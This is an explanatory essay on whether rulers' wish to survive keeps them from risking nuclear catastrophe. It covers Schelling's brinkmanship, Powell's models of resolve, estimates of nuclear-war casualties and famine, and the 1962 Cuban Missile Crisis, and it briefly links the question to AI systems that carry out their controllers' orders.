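# Leaders who gamble on civilizational catastrophe in war and brinkmanship

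## Why expect a ruler's wish to survive to prevent catastrophe?

Heads of state have at times knowingly risked destroying their own country, or much of the world with it. The best-known case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A few leaders have ordered destruction once they expected to lose everything. In the best-known such order, the Nero Decree of March 1945, Adolf Hitler told officials to wreck Germany's industry, transport and supplies before the Allies could take them. Historians and political scientists study such episodes partly to learn what holds a leader back, and one common answer is that the leader would die too.

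The answer matters for artificial intelligence as well as for nuclear weapons. If the wish to survive reliably stops rulers short of catastrophe, it also limits the harm an AI system could do by carrying out every order its controller gives. If it does not, obedience is no safeguard, because the system would carry out a catastrophic order like any other.

### The argument and its premises

In its strongest form, the argument assumes only that rulers want to go on living and realize that a global catastrophe would endanger them too. It therefore applies even to rulers who despise their own subjects and whom courts, elections and conscience fail to restrain. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the people able to order it have included Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong. That record is consistent with the argument, but also with luck and with other motives, such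 as the wish to keep power or to save the nation, so it cannot settle the question alone.

In ordinary nuclear deterrence, the threat of death comes from enemy retaliation. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces a stronger version to the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, who argued in the 1980s that smoke from burning Soviet-bloc cities would chill the climate enough to endanger the United States even if it suffered little retaliation. Later climate scientists called this "self-assured destruction". A government that thinks it can destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike has less reason to fear retaliation, but the danger from the smoke still gives it a reason not to attack.

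For self-preservation to prevent catastrophe, five things must be true at once, of the same ruler at the same moment.

1. The ruler wants to live. This fails if the ruler is suicidal or dying, or puts revenge or a cause above staying alive.
2. The catastrophe would kill the ruler. This fails if a bunker, a stockpile or plain distance lets the ruler outlive the people destroyed.
3. The ruler can foresee it. This fails if advisers do not know the consequences, do not report them, or report them to someone who will not believe them.
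4. The ruler chooses outcomes and not merely risks. This fails if each step only raises the chance of disaster a little, so that the ruler never faces a plain choice between living and dying.
5. Backing down does not threaten the ruler as much. This fails for a cornered ruler, one who expects defeat or concession to bring loss of power, prison or death.

A ruler who expects to be executed after a surrender can have a reason to gamble on catastrophe because he wishes to survive.

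Burr (2023), who has reviewed official estimates of nuclear casualties, describes a 1962 exchange from declassified American records that appears to show restraint. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that he opposed Air Force proposals for a first-strike capability because, in a projected war in 1968, about 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles would survive the American strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans, even with fallout protection. McNamara did not consider that "acceptable", and Kennedy let the recommendation stand. The two men were weighing the deaths of citizens, though, so the exchange is good evidence that leaders wish to save the nation but only indirect evidence about their wish to save themselves.

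Leaders also did not always foresee how destructive a war would be. When officials briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1955 on what thermonuclear weapons would do, he did not at first believe them, and they had to brief him again.

A ruler can accept a higher risk of catastrophe without wanting one. Daniel Ellsberg (2009) describes an example in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*. He came across it while studying nuclear command for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. By 1958 President Eisenhower had secretly authorised commanders overseas to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis if he was incapacitated or if they lost contact with Washington, so that a strike on the capital could not paralyse retaliation. The admiral commanding in the Pacific then passed the same authority to commanders below him. Ellsberg found that communications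 failed about once a day on average between Washington and Hawaii, and about as often between Hawaii and the western Pacific. Nobody involved wanted a war, but to make retaliation surer, Eisenhower accepted a higher chance of a launch that no president had ordered.

Small risks also accumulate. A leader who takes a 2 per cent chance of disaster ten times runs a total risk of about 18 per cent without ever choosing disaster. Leaders take this kind of risk in brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk so that the other side gives way first.

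### Accepting a risk and ordering destruction

A ruler's wish to survive is a much better barrier against ordering people or machines to cause a catastrophe than against taking actions that the ruler knows may lead to one. Rulers who expect to live have every reason not to order their own deaths, but they may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying for a large enough prize.

Orders are also easier to document than risks. An order usually leaves a text or witnesses, though these show what the ruler intended, not what subordinates did. When everyone survived a risk, scholars have only later estimates of how large it was, and they can dispute those indefinitely.

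War plans fall between the two. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for general nuclear war that Eisenhower approved shortly before leaving office, listed 151 "urban-industrial" targets alongside the military ones. According to Ellsberg, it prescribed the same target list whether the United States struck first, struck just ahead of an expected Soviet attack, or retaliated. Large Chinese cities were on the list even for a war in which China had no part, and the planners held no forces in reserve. The United States had also committed itself to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend West Berlin. On Ellsberg's reading, that commitment meant the Soviet government could set off the plan by occupying the city. Although by Ellsberg's account the plan privately appalled Eisenhower, he had therefore decided most of an attack in advance and accepted a risk that someone else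 would set it off.

### Three scales of destruction

Whether a catastrophe would kill the ruler depends largely on how widely the destruction spreads. Extinction would kill the ruler by definition, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, point out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. They judge that nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

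Civilizational catastrophe means destruction that could end organised society across much of the world, whether or not humanity goes extinct. It would kill most rulers' subjects and perhaps most rulers. But heads of state have first claim on shelter, guards and stored food, so they are more likely to survive than almost anyone else. National destruction is smaller in scale. One country stops functioning while others carry on, and its ruler may escape to one of them.

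Governments have planned for catastrophes short of the end of the world, and have sometimes counted them as wins. People who invoke self-preservation tend to picture the end of the world instead. In 1958 a secret subcommittee of the US National Security Council imagined a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons, followed by American retaliation. According to the subcommittee's figures, reported by Burr, the war would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans. It would also kill 196 million of the 952 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within 30 days. The subcommittee nonetheless concluded that the balance of strength afterwards would favour the United States.

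A ruler could not count on confining the damage to one country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns in its white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a "limited" exchange could cause food, water, power and financial systems to fail far beyond the blast zones, just when people most needed their governments.

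### What American planners expected around 1961

In the spring of 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how many people their plan for general war would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg, who drafted the question, expected them to have no answer, but they sent a graph within about a week. It showed 275 million deaths in the first hours, rising to 325 million after six months as people died of injuries and fallout.

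Ellsberg then drafted a second question, about the rest of the world. The Joint Chiefs predicted roughly 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, and at least 100 million from fallout in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. Western Europe might lose another 100 million people, depending on the wind. Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million, around a fifth of the people then alive. The Joint Chiefs had counted only deaths from American weapons, not from Soviet retaliation.

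The documents available to researchers give lower numbers. Burr cites a 1961 Joint Chiefs report on a possible war over West Berlin, which estimated that a full-force American attack would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people. The smaller force on constant alert would kill about 80 million. Including Chinese deaths, the full-force total was 212 million. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds 2.3 million Poles.

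Nobody has found the paper that Ellsberg described, although many Pentagon records from those years still await processing. The gap between his figure of 600 million and the documented 212 million is probably due in part to coverage, since his figures ran to six months and included far more countries. The 600 million figure rests on Ellsberg's testimony, though he was well placed to know.

Both figures probably understate how many people the attack would have killed. American planners estimated deaths from blast and fallout but left out fire, which they found harder to predict. Ellsberg thought that including fire would at least double his total, to a billion or more. A 1969 government study noted that leaving out fire made its own death estimates too low.

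A 1967 interagency report estimated that a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million by 1968. An American president's own chance of dying in a nuclear war he had started was presumably rising too, so self-preservation gave presidents less reason for caution at the start of the decade than at its end.

### Famine after nuclear war

None of these estimates covered the climate. Scientists first modelled "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s, so fear of it could not have restrained the leaders who handled the nuclear crises of the 1950s and 1960s. In the proposed mechanism, if fires in burning cities are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out and it can block sunlight for years. The surface cools, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

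Researchers dispute how many people would starve. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that a university-led team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion. Nearly all of them would die of hunger. In the modellers' largest case, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly, and within about four years the world's crops supply some 90 per cent fewer calories. The toll depends heavily on the number of weapons used. A war with 100 bombs of roughly Hiroshima size would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year.

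Critics dispute two parts of the estimate. Jon Reisner of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, and his colleagues calculate that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, making the effects milder. Other researchers question the 2022 model's assumption that countries would stop trading food altogether and adapt only a little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* contrasts this assumption with work by Rivers and colleagues (2024), who found that continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. That result depends on extensive international cooperation right after a nuclear war. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found that even smaller nuclear exchanges would disrupt trade severely.

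The most recent official American assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), leaves the dispute between these camps unresolved. The committee behind it, commissioned by Congress, reviewed existing research but ran no models of its own and gave no death toll, and fallout was outside its remit. It found the largest uncertainties in how cities burn, what the fires emit and how societies would respond, and stressed that uncertainty accumulates at every step from detonation to harvest. It also criticized many earlier studies for assuming exchanges far larger than present arsenals allow, or for assuming that states would fire their whole arsenals when about half is more likely. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the estimate of 5 billion deaths.

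Ross calls the assessment comprehensive but cautious, and he thinks the scientific dispute follows institutional interests: university scientists mostly find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a first-strike posture, mostly doubt it. We can't tell from these interests who is right about soot, and Ross accepts that large uncertainties remain. Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, complains in the abstract for an October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that no federal agency has set up the research programme the Academies recommended. He puts possible deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions and thinks environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, though he concedes that those deaths are hard to predict.

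The dispute matters to a ruler deciding whether to strike, because self-assured destruction restrains only someone who believes in it. According to Ross, Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. When the United Nations voted in December 2024 to set up a new scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, and the United States abstained. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

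## Why would a leader who wants to live risk nuclear war?

In the 1950s American strategists foresaw a time when the United States and the Soviet Union would each have a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an all-out nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Once both sides have it, neither can easily threaten nuclear war, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. This weakened the American nuclear commitment to West Berlin, because Soviet leaders who thought the president wanted to live should have expected him to break that commitment.

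Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats this credibility problem as the central puzzle of nuclear deterrence. Soviet threats should have been no more credible than American ones, so the two arsenals should have cancelled each other out. Yet governments still used the danger of nuclear war to pressure each other in crises over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba.

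### The game of Chicken

The usual model of such a standoff is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road and the one who swerves loses. The table gives each side's payoffs, with the first side's listed first. The illustrative values are 1 for winning, 0 for backing down, and -9 for a disaster that both suffer.

| | Second side backs down | Second side holds firm |
|---|---|---|
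| **First side backs down** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First side holds firm** | 1, 0 | −9, −9 |

A driver should hold firm if he is sure the other will swerve, and swerve if he is sure the other won't. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that he himself can't swerve, even if he would like to.

The American economist Thomas Schelling showed how much depends on who has to act last. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a driver leaves his car across a road, so an approaching driver has to decide whether to collide. If the approaching driver wants the road cleared, he is in a weaker position because he would have to make himself unable to stop. A deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from starting something. A threat meant to make someone act or undo something, which Schelling calls "compellent", is generally harder to make believable.

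Governments can sometimes bind themselves in advance to fight. Schelling describes American troops in Europe as a "trip wire" meant to convince Soviet leaders that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not Washington wanted to join it. But a leader who truly commits himself to certain disaster has no way out if the other side misunderstands him, or has committed itself too.

### Threats that leave something to chance

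Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. The leader takes a step that could lead to nuclear war without anyone deciding to start one. A radar operator might misread a signal, an officer might exceed his orders, or one government might panic, thinking the other is about to strike. These events become more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and commanders have less time to check what they see. For the threat to be credible, the adversary only has to believe that the leader does not fully control what happens next, not that he would choose to die.

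Schelling illustrates brinkmanship with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. To give his companion a reason to row, he has to put them both in real danger by rocking the boat, which may then tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

Schelling also imagined a purer version, in which a government sets up a box containing a roulette wheel, proves to its adversary that nobody can switch the box off, and lets the wheel spin once a day until the adversary complies. Each spin has a small, known chance of starting a total war. The government never decides to start one, so the adversary has no reason to doubt the threat just because the government wants to survive.

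Schelling pictured the brink as a curved, uneven slope that grows steeper further down, rather than the sharp cliff edge people usually imagine. A leader can walk onto the slope without meaning to fall, but neither he nor anyone watching knows exactly how likely he is to slip. On a cliff edge, he could stand safely until he chose to jump, and nobody would expect him to.

The uncertainty in a leader's threat to retaliate has to come from events outside his control. If he says only that he may retaliate and keeps the choice to himself, the enemy can guess that he will choose to live.

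Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, also appeals to a frightened leader because he may survive if the threat fails. If he threatens certain war and the adversary ignores him, he must either fight or lose his credibility. If he creates a one-in-twenty chance of war and the adversary still goes ahead, he has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. Schelling thought that the United States had used this kind of pressure when it sent troops to Lebanon in 1958, and that the landing succeeded because it was risky, but he offered no test of this interpretation.

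### The break-even risk

How much risk should such a leader accept? Give backing down a value of 0, winning a value of B, and disaster a loss of L to the leader. Let p be the chance that holding firm ends in disaster, and assume for now that it otherwise ends in victory. Holding firm then has an expected value of:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

The leader prefers to hold firm while this is greater than 0, which means while:

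p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the chance of disaster below which the leader prefers holding firm to backing down. With B = 1 and L = 9, it is 10 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, his expected gain from winning is 0.95 and his expected loss from disaster is 0.45, so he holds firm.

A stronger wish to survive lowers the break-even risk but does not bring it to zero. If a leader counts his own death as 99 times as bad as winning is good, he will still accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. He would refuse every risk only if he treated his death as infinitely bad, and people who drive cars or climb mountains do not treat theirs that way. A larger prize raises the break-even risk, which reaches 50 per cent when winning is as good as death is bad. These figures assume that the leader loses nothing by backing down. If he would lose power, his break-even risk is higher.

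Schelling derived the same expression by asking how dangerous a threat must be before its target prefers to comply. If the target gets 0 for complying, 1 for defying the threat without disaster, and −X for disaster, the chance of disaster has to exceed 1/(1 + X). He then allowed for threats that fail for reasons unrelated to their size, perhaps because the target has misheard or can no longer turn back. The threatener therefore wants the smallest risk that will still make the target comply.

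Suppose each side would lose 9 in a disaster, and the threatener creates a risk of disaster just above 10 per cent if the threat fails. By Schelling's formula, the threat is worth making if its chance of failing is below about 53 per cent. With an even chance of failure, the threatener runs roughly a 5 per cent risk of disaster but still expects to come out slightly ahead, so a leader who wants to live can calculate correctly and still make the threat.

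### Powell's contest of resolve

Robert Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned Schelling's idea into a model of a crisis. Two states take turns deciding whether to quit or accept a somewhat greater risk. The crisis ends when one of them finds the risk intolerable or when events get out of control. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail. The break-even risk is the same idea applied to one leader's gains and losses.

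In this model, a crisis develops only when each leader thinks he may be the more resolute one. Suppose one will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent and the other up to 6 per cent. If both know who is more resolute, even without knowing the exact figures, the second leader can see that he will lose however hard he pushes, so he gives way at once and nobody runs any risk. If each thinks he may be the more resolute one, both may raise the risk until it reaches 6 per cent, when the second leader quits, unless disaster has already happened.

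In this model, two leaders who both want to live endanger themselves because neither knows how badly the other wants to win. Powell stresses that even leaders who hate raising the risk may do so if they hate backing down more, and he interprets the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the 1962 crisis this way.

In the model, protecting leaders can also make them more dangerous. Powell applied it to American missile defence and concluded that, unless the defence were extremely effective, it would probably raise both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk of weapons getting through. A partial defence lowers the expected loss from a disaster, so American leaders press their interests harder, even if they don't overrate the defence. In the example above, reducing the loss from 9 to 4 doubles the break-even risk to 20 per cent. A deep bunker should have a similar effect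 on a ruler who cares only about himself.

In practice, leaders choose how much force to use as well as whether to quit, and more force usually brings more risk. Powell (2015) added this trade-off to the model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. In his version, the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can ease the trade-off if it has a conventional operation that could succeed without more escalation than it is willing to accept.

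### The leader's losses and everyone else's

So far L has counted only what the leader would lose. Other people's deaths in a nuclear war count in his calculation only if he chooses to care about them. If counting everyone's losses raised L from 9 to 999, the break-even risk would fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Any risk between those two figures is worth running for the leader but too high for the world. At 5 per cent, the leader has an expected gain of 0.5, while everyone together has an expected loss of about 49. A leader who wants to live and has calculated correctly can still take the risk, because he bears only a small part of the harm. Even 999 is probably too low for a war with the estimated hundreds of millions or billions of deaths, and any higher figure widens the gap.

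A leader who cared fully about his citizens and about foreigners would use a figure close to the world's, and many leaders surely fall between the extremes. In this example, self-preservation by itself stops a leader from running a 20 per cent risk but still lets him run a risk a hundred times larger than the world should bear.

Such risks also accumulate from one crisis to the next. If five crises each carry an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all five is about 59 per cent (0.9^5), so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per crisis, it would be about half of 1 per cent. Different leaders may handle the five crises, and each may think his own gamble reasonable.

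The same thing can happen within one crisis. Schelling describes a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent chance of disaster for every week the adversary refuses to comply. By the eleventh week the total risk has passed 10 per cent. A leader with a break-even risk of 10 per cent would have refused to take that whole risk on the first day. But he has already survived the earlier weeks, so their danger no longer counts in his decision. As long as he believes the adversary will give in next week, he considers only another 1 per cent each time, and he can go on almost indefinitely.

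### Does nuclear danger make leaders cautious?

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for optimism in 1981. He argued that leaders in a conventional war are unsure whether they will win or lose, and that they often go to war because they overrate their chances. In a nuclear war they would be unsure whether they would survive. Even a ruler who is bad at judging odds can see that and becomes careful. On Waltz's view, L is so large and so obvious that leaders stay well away from the slope.

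The central fact in his favour is that the great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, calls the optimists' explanation the "nuclear peace" and points out that it depends on the risk of unintended escalation. No state would deliberately launch a strategic attack on a well-armed nuclear rival over a minor issue, but leaders avoid conventional war because they fear it might turn nuclear by accident.

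The optimists' argument therefore depends on the danger being real. If leaders could rely on nuclear weapons never to go off by mistake, they would have less reason to avoid smaller wars. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested this idea, known as the stability-instability paradox, on a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Leaders seem to fight more when they feel safer from nuclear war, which fits Waltz's claim that fear restrains them but also means that this restraint comes with a continuing risk of nuclear war.

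A leader who fears nuclear war may strike harder in a conventional war to end it sooner. In Schram's model, a conventional war carries some chance of turning nuclear for as long as it lasts, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. Suppose the rate of nuclear escalation is 1 per cent a month. With illustrative values in his formula, an even contest lasts about nine months on average and has a 9 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. A contest in which one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning lasts three and a half months on average, and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 3.5 per cent. Schram thinks this helps explain the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and India's decisive action in Kashmir in 2019, though the model's fit with these two cases does not show what the leaders were thinking.

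He also notes that both Cold War alliances spent enormous sums every year on conventional forces to prepare for an attack by the other. Despite the nuclear peace, their governments did not trust the enemy's fear of death enough to disarm.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objected that military organisations, not leaders, operate nuclear arsenals, and that these organisations have their own routines, interests and blind spots. As Powell observes, Waltz drew his conclusions from a theory of how states behave in the international system, and Sagan countered with a theory of organisations. However much a president wants to live, a sensor can still fail and a distant crew can still misread its orders. Sagan worried about arrangements like the delegated launch authority that Ellsberg found in the Pacific.

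Waltz and Sagan could largely agree about what a leader wants and still disagree about how well the chain of command carries out his cautious intentions. Sagan has the better argument on that point, because Waltz's case depends on the military doing roughly what frightened leaders intend. But the evidence for Sagan's view consists of mishaps that did not lead to war, and an optimist can answer that in every case someone noticed the error or chose not to act on it.

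### How often coercion works, and how leaders lose control

The formula was based on the assumption that a leader who holds firm will win unless disaster comes first. History gives little reason for such confidence. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made by states between 1918 and 2001. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. The two political scientists explain why in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book. A coercer has to convince the target that it can take what it wants by force, or cause so much pain that the target gives in. Nuclear weapons are of limited use for conquering territory, and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the coercer.

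Suppose that even without a disaster, holding firm succeeds only three times in ten and otherwise ends no better than backing down. In the formula, with B = 1 and L = 9, this lowers the break-even risk from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. A leader who had studied Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings should be much more careful, but leaders who overrate their chances of success will not be. Powell's model suggests that crises tend to involve such leaders, since both sides enter expecting the other to give way.

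Matthew Kroenig takes a more favourable view of nuclear coercion. He argues that a state with a superior arsenal will run greater risks because it can hope to destroy many of the enemy's weapons and so limit the damage to itself. In effect, this lowers L. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) doubt that a leader could rely on limiting the damage this way. They compare the two states to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. One may try to cut the rope before pushing the other off, but the knife may be too blunt, or the other climber may see it and act first.

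Pauly and McDermott's main argument is that accidents rarely start a nuclear war by themselves. Unless a government has built a machine that retaliates automatically, someone still has to choose how to respond to a false warning or a downed aircraft. This supports Waltz's case at first, since it gives a frightened leader a chance to stop. But they add that the person choosing may be angry, humiliated or exhausted, and may mistake an accident for a hostile act.

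They identify three sources of risk: accidents, a leader's lack of self-control, and a leader's lack of control over others. These can combine, as when a subordinate fires without permission and the other side's leader, assuming his opponent ordered it, retaliates in anger. Because neither leader can be sure how the other will react, each has some reason to fear an irrational choice, and that fear gives a threat its force. Madman theory is about leaders who gain from seeming irrational, but this fear requires only that leaders have ordinary tempers.

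Pauly and McDermott criticise Schelling for leaving human beings out of his account of brinkmanship. This is partly unfair, because he listed panic and misjudgment among the causes of inadvertent war and wrote that officials in a crisis have limited intellectual and emotional abilities. But he mostly treated these failings as part of the risk a leader creates, whereas Pauly and McDermott look at the leader who must decide after something has gone wrong. Their article proposes a theory and does not measure how often emotion changes such decisions.

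If they are right, the break-even calculation has a further weakness. A calm leader at the start of a crisis has to estimate p, which depends partly on what he will do after days without sleep and a public humiliation. Even if he badly wants to live, he may not be able to vouch for how he will act by then.

### What the absence of nuclear war can show

Optimists can reply that all these dangers have been present for decades, and no crisis has ended in nuclear war. This is evidence against the most alarming estimates. If there had been 20 independent crises, each with a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been only about 12 per cent. So the average risk was probably lower than 10 per cent, unless the world has been rather lucky.

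We can learn much less from the record about smaller risks. The chance of surviving all 20 crises would have been about 82 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent per crisis, and about 98 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so 20 peaceful endings would be unsurprising in either case. Yet in the earlier example, a risk of 0.1 per cent was just tolerable for the world, and 1 per cent was ten times too high. To be 95 per cent confident that the average risk was below 0.1 per cent, we would need about 3,000 crises without a nuclear war.

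Schelling made a similar point about the people in a crisis. Surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe, and a government that gets its way in a crisis without a war has little reason to lower its original estimate of the danger. But the temptation to lower it is obvious, and a leader who does will enter the next crisis more willing to raise the risk.

Even the number 20 is open to dispute. Bell and Macdonald (2019) note in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that scholars must decide which cases to include, allow for selection effects, and work out what would otherwise have happened. Selection can hide evidence that supports the optimists. In Powell's model, the less resolute state often avoids a challenge altogether, so some of the caution that Waltz described would leave no crisis to count. The recorded crises also carried different risks. An average over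 the Cuban missile crisis and a minor naval incident could look reassuring even if one of them had come very close to disaster.

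## How much risk did Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro accept in 1962?

The Cuban missile crisis is unusually well documented. From the mid-1980s, the scholars James Blight and Janet Lang brought together American, Soviet and Cuban officials who had taken part, to compare what they had wanted, known and feared. The National Security Archive describes this work in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (2018). President John F. Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Fidel Castro, who had led Cuba since 1959, made the main decisions. Each was badly wrong about at least one of the others, so none of them knew how large a risk he was taking.

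### Khrushchev sends missiles to Cuba

In April 1961 Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Castro. That November Kennedy authorised Operation Mongoose, a covert programme against Castro's government. In March 1962 a report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to invent a pretext for invasion, such as blowing up an American ship at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in eastern Cuba and blaming the Cubans. Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) reprints the proposal. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, nonetheless insisted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001) that neither he nor the president had intended to invade. If he was right, Khrushchev and Castro were preparing for an invasion that Kennedy did not plan, though they had good reason to expect one.

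Khrushchev offered Castro the missiles in May 1962. In memoirs he taped after losing power, he recalled planning to send 42 of them, each with a one-megaton warhead, and to announce them only once they were in place. He wanted them to deter an attack on Cuba. In *Remarks during a Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro, 1992), delivered in Havana thirty years later, Castro said he accepted them to strengthen the whole socialist bloc. He said he would have refused them if only Cuba's defence had been at stake, because they would make his country look like a Soviet base.

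Castro urged Khrushchev to announce their agreement to station missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev refused. Soviet officials kept assuring Washington that there were no offensive missiles on the island, and on 4 September Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues" would arise if any appeared. The Soviet build-up had been under way since July, so Kennedy was trying to deter something Khrushchev had already begun. His public warning also made it harder for him to tolerate the missiles when he found them. Because Khrushchev hid the deployment, he did not learn how Kennedy would react until it was too late to stop quietly.

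Khrushchev seems to have expected little trouble. Castro recalled Khrushchev telling him that Kennedy would have to "swallow" the missiles once they were there. Khrushchev also had no good answer if Kennedy blockaded Cuba. *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (Zubok, 1995) quotes Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's closest ally in the leadership, explaining to Castro in November that the Soviet navy could not blockade any American base in return. In a conversation printed alongside the article, Castro called Khrushchev's actions too risky. He thought six regiments of Soviet troops would have protected Cuba, because the Americans would never have dared to attack them.

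Castro said this with hindsight, and his six regiments would not have improved the Soviet position in the nuclear arms race. But they would have served as a trip wire, as American troops did in Europe, without putting missiles within range of Washington. Khrushchev chose the more dangerous way of defending Cuba, apparently because he thought Kennedy would give in.

### Kennedy chooses a blockade

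An American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of the 16th. McNamara estimated that the missiles, once ready, would put 90 million Americans at risk. Kennedy decided at once that the missiles had to be removed. He gathered about fifteen advisers, known as the ExComm, told them to debate the options without him, and kept the discovery secret for almost a week so that he would not have to respond in a hurry.

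McNamara later argued that the missiles had not changed the nuclear balance, because both before and after the deployment the United States could deter a Soviet attack but could not destroy all the Soviet Union's weapons in a first strike. On this view, Kennedy took risks to uphold his public warning, keep the allies' trust in American promises and protect his own political position before the congressional elections on 6 November, rather than to save his country from a new danger of defeat. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, Robert Kennedy told him during the crisis that the president had staked his political fate on Soviet assurances.

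At the first ExComm meeting most advisers wanted an immediate air attack. By the end of the week they were offering the president either a naval blockade, which he would call a "quarantine", or an air strike that would almost certainly lead to an invasion. When Kennedy heard both proposals on 21 October, most still favoured the attack. The air force had planned 1,080 sorties for the first day. Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would command them, whether they would destroy every missile. Sweeney replied that he could not rule out one or two surviving with their warheads, ready to fire. McNamara, who had argued for the blockade, knew from this answer that Kennedy would choose it.

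The risk Kennedy turned down was much larger than he knew. The CIA believed that the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived, but about 162 were on the island. According to McNamara, some 90 of them were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could use against an invasion force. American estimates put 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba, but as Unredacted notes, there were about 43,000 Soviet troops, some of them within fifteen miles of Guantánamo and armed with nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed the base in minutes. McNamara learned about the warheads only in January 1992. He and Kennedy had forbidden the American invasion force to carry nuclear weapons, and nobody had warned its troops that they would face nuclear fire.

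Kennedy's caution had allowed for dangers he did not know about. His advisers had seen the same photographs and heard the same general, yet most of them still wanted to attack. A president who followed the majority would have started a war based on a mistaken belief about the warheads.

The blockade had risks of its own. Kennedy announced it on television on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Arms Control Association, 2012) notes that he implied secret diplomacy would not have been enough and did not say what he would do if Soviet ships challenged the blockade. A public demand was harder for Khrushchev to meet than a private one, and harder for Kennedy to drop. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chapter critical of Kennedy, calls the decision to go to the brink irresponsible and says the administration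 knew it was unnecessary. Nobody can test whether a private approach would have worked.

On 24 October, the day the blockade began, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for war. The alert made a surprise attack on American forces less likely to succeed and showed Moscow that Kennedy was serious, but it also made an accidental war more likely.

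That day Kennedy read an angry letter from Khrushchev and concluded that the Soviet ships were coming through. Khrushchev had ordered them back before he sent it, but Kennedy had to decide what to do next without knowing that. According to Unredacted, the ships turned round more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line, so the "eyeball to eyeball" naval standoff that Kennedy's secretary of state liked to describe never took place.

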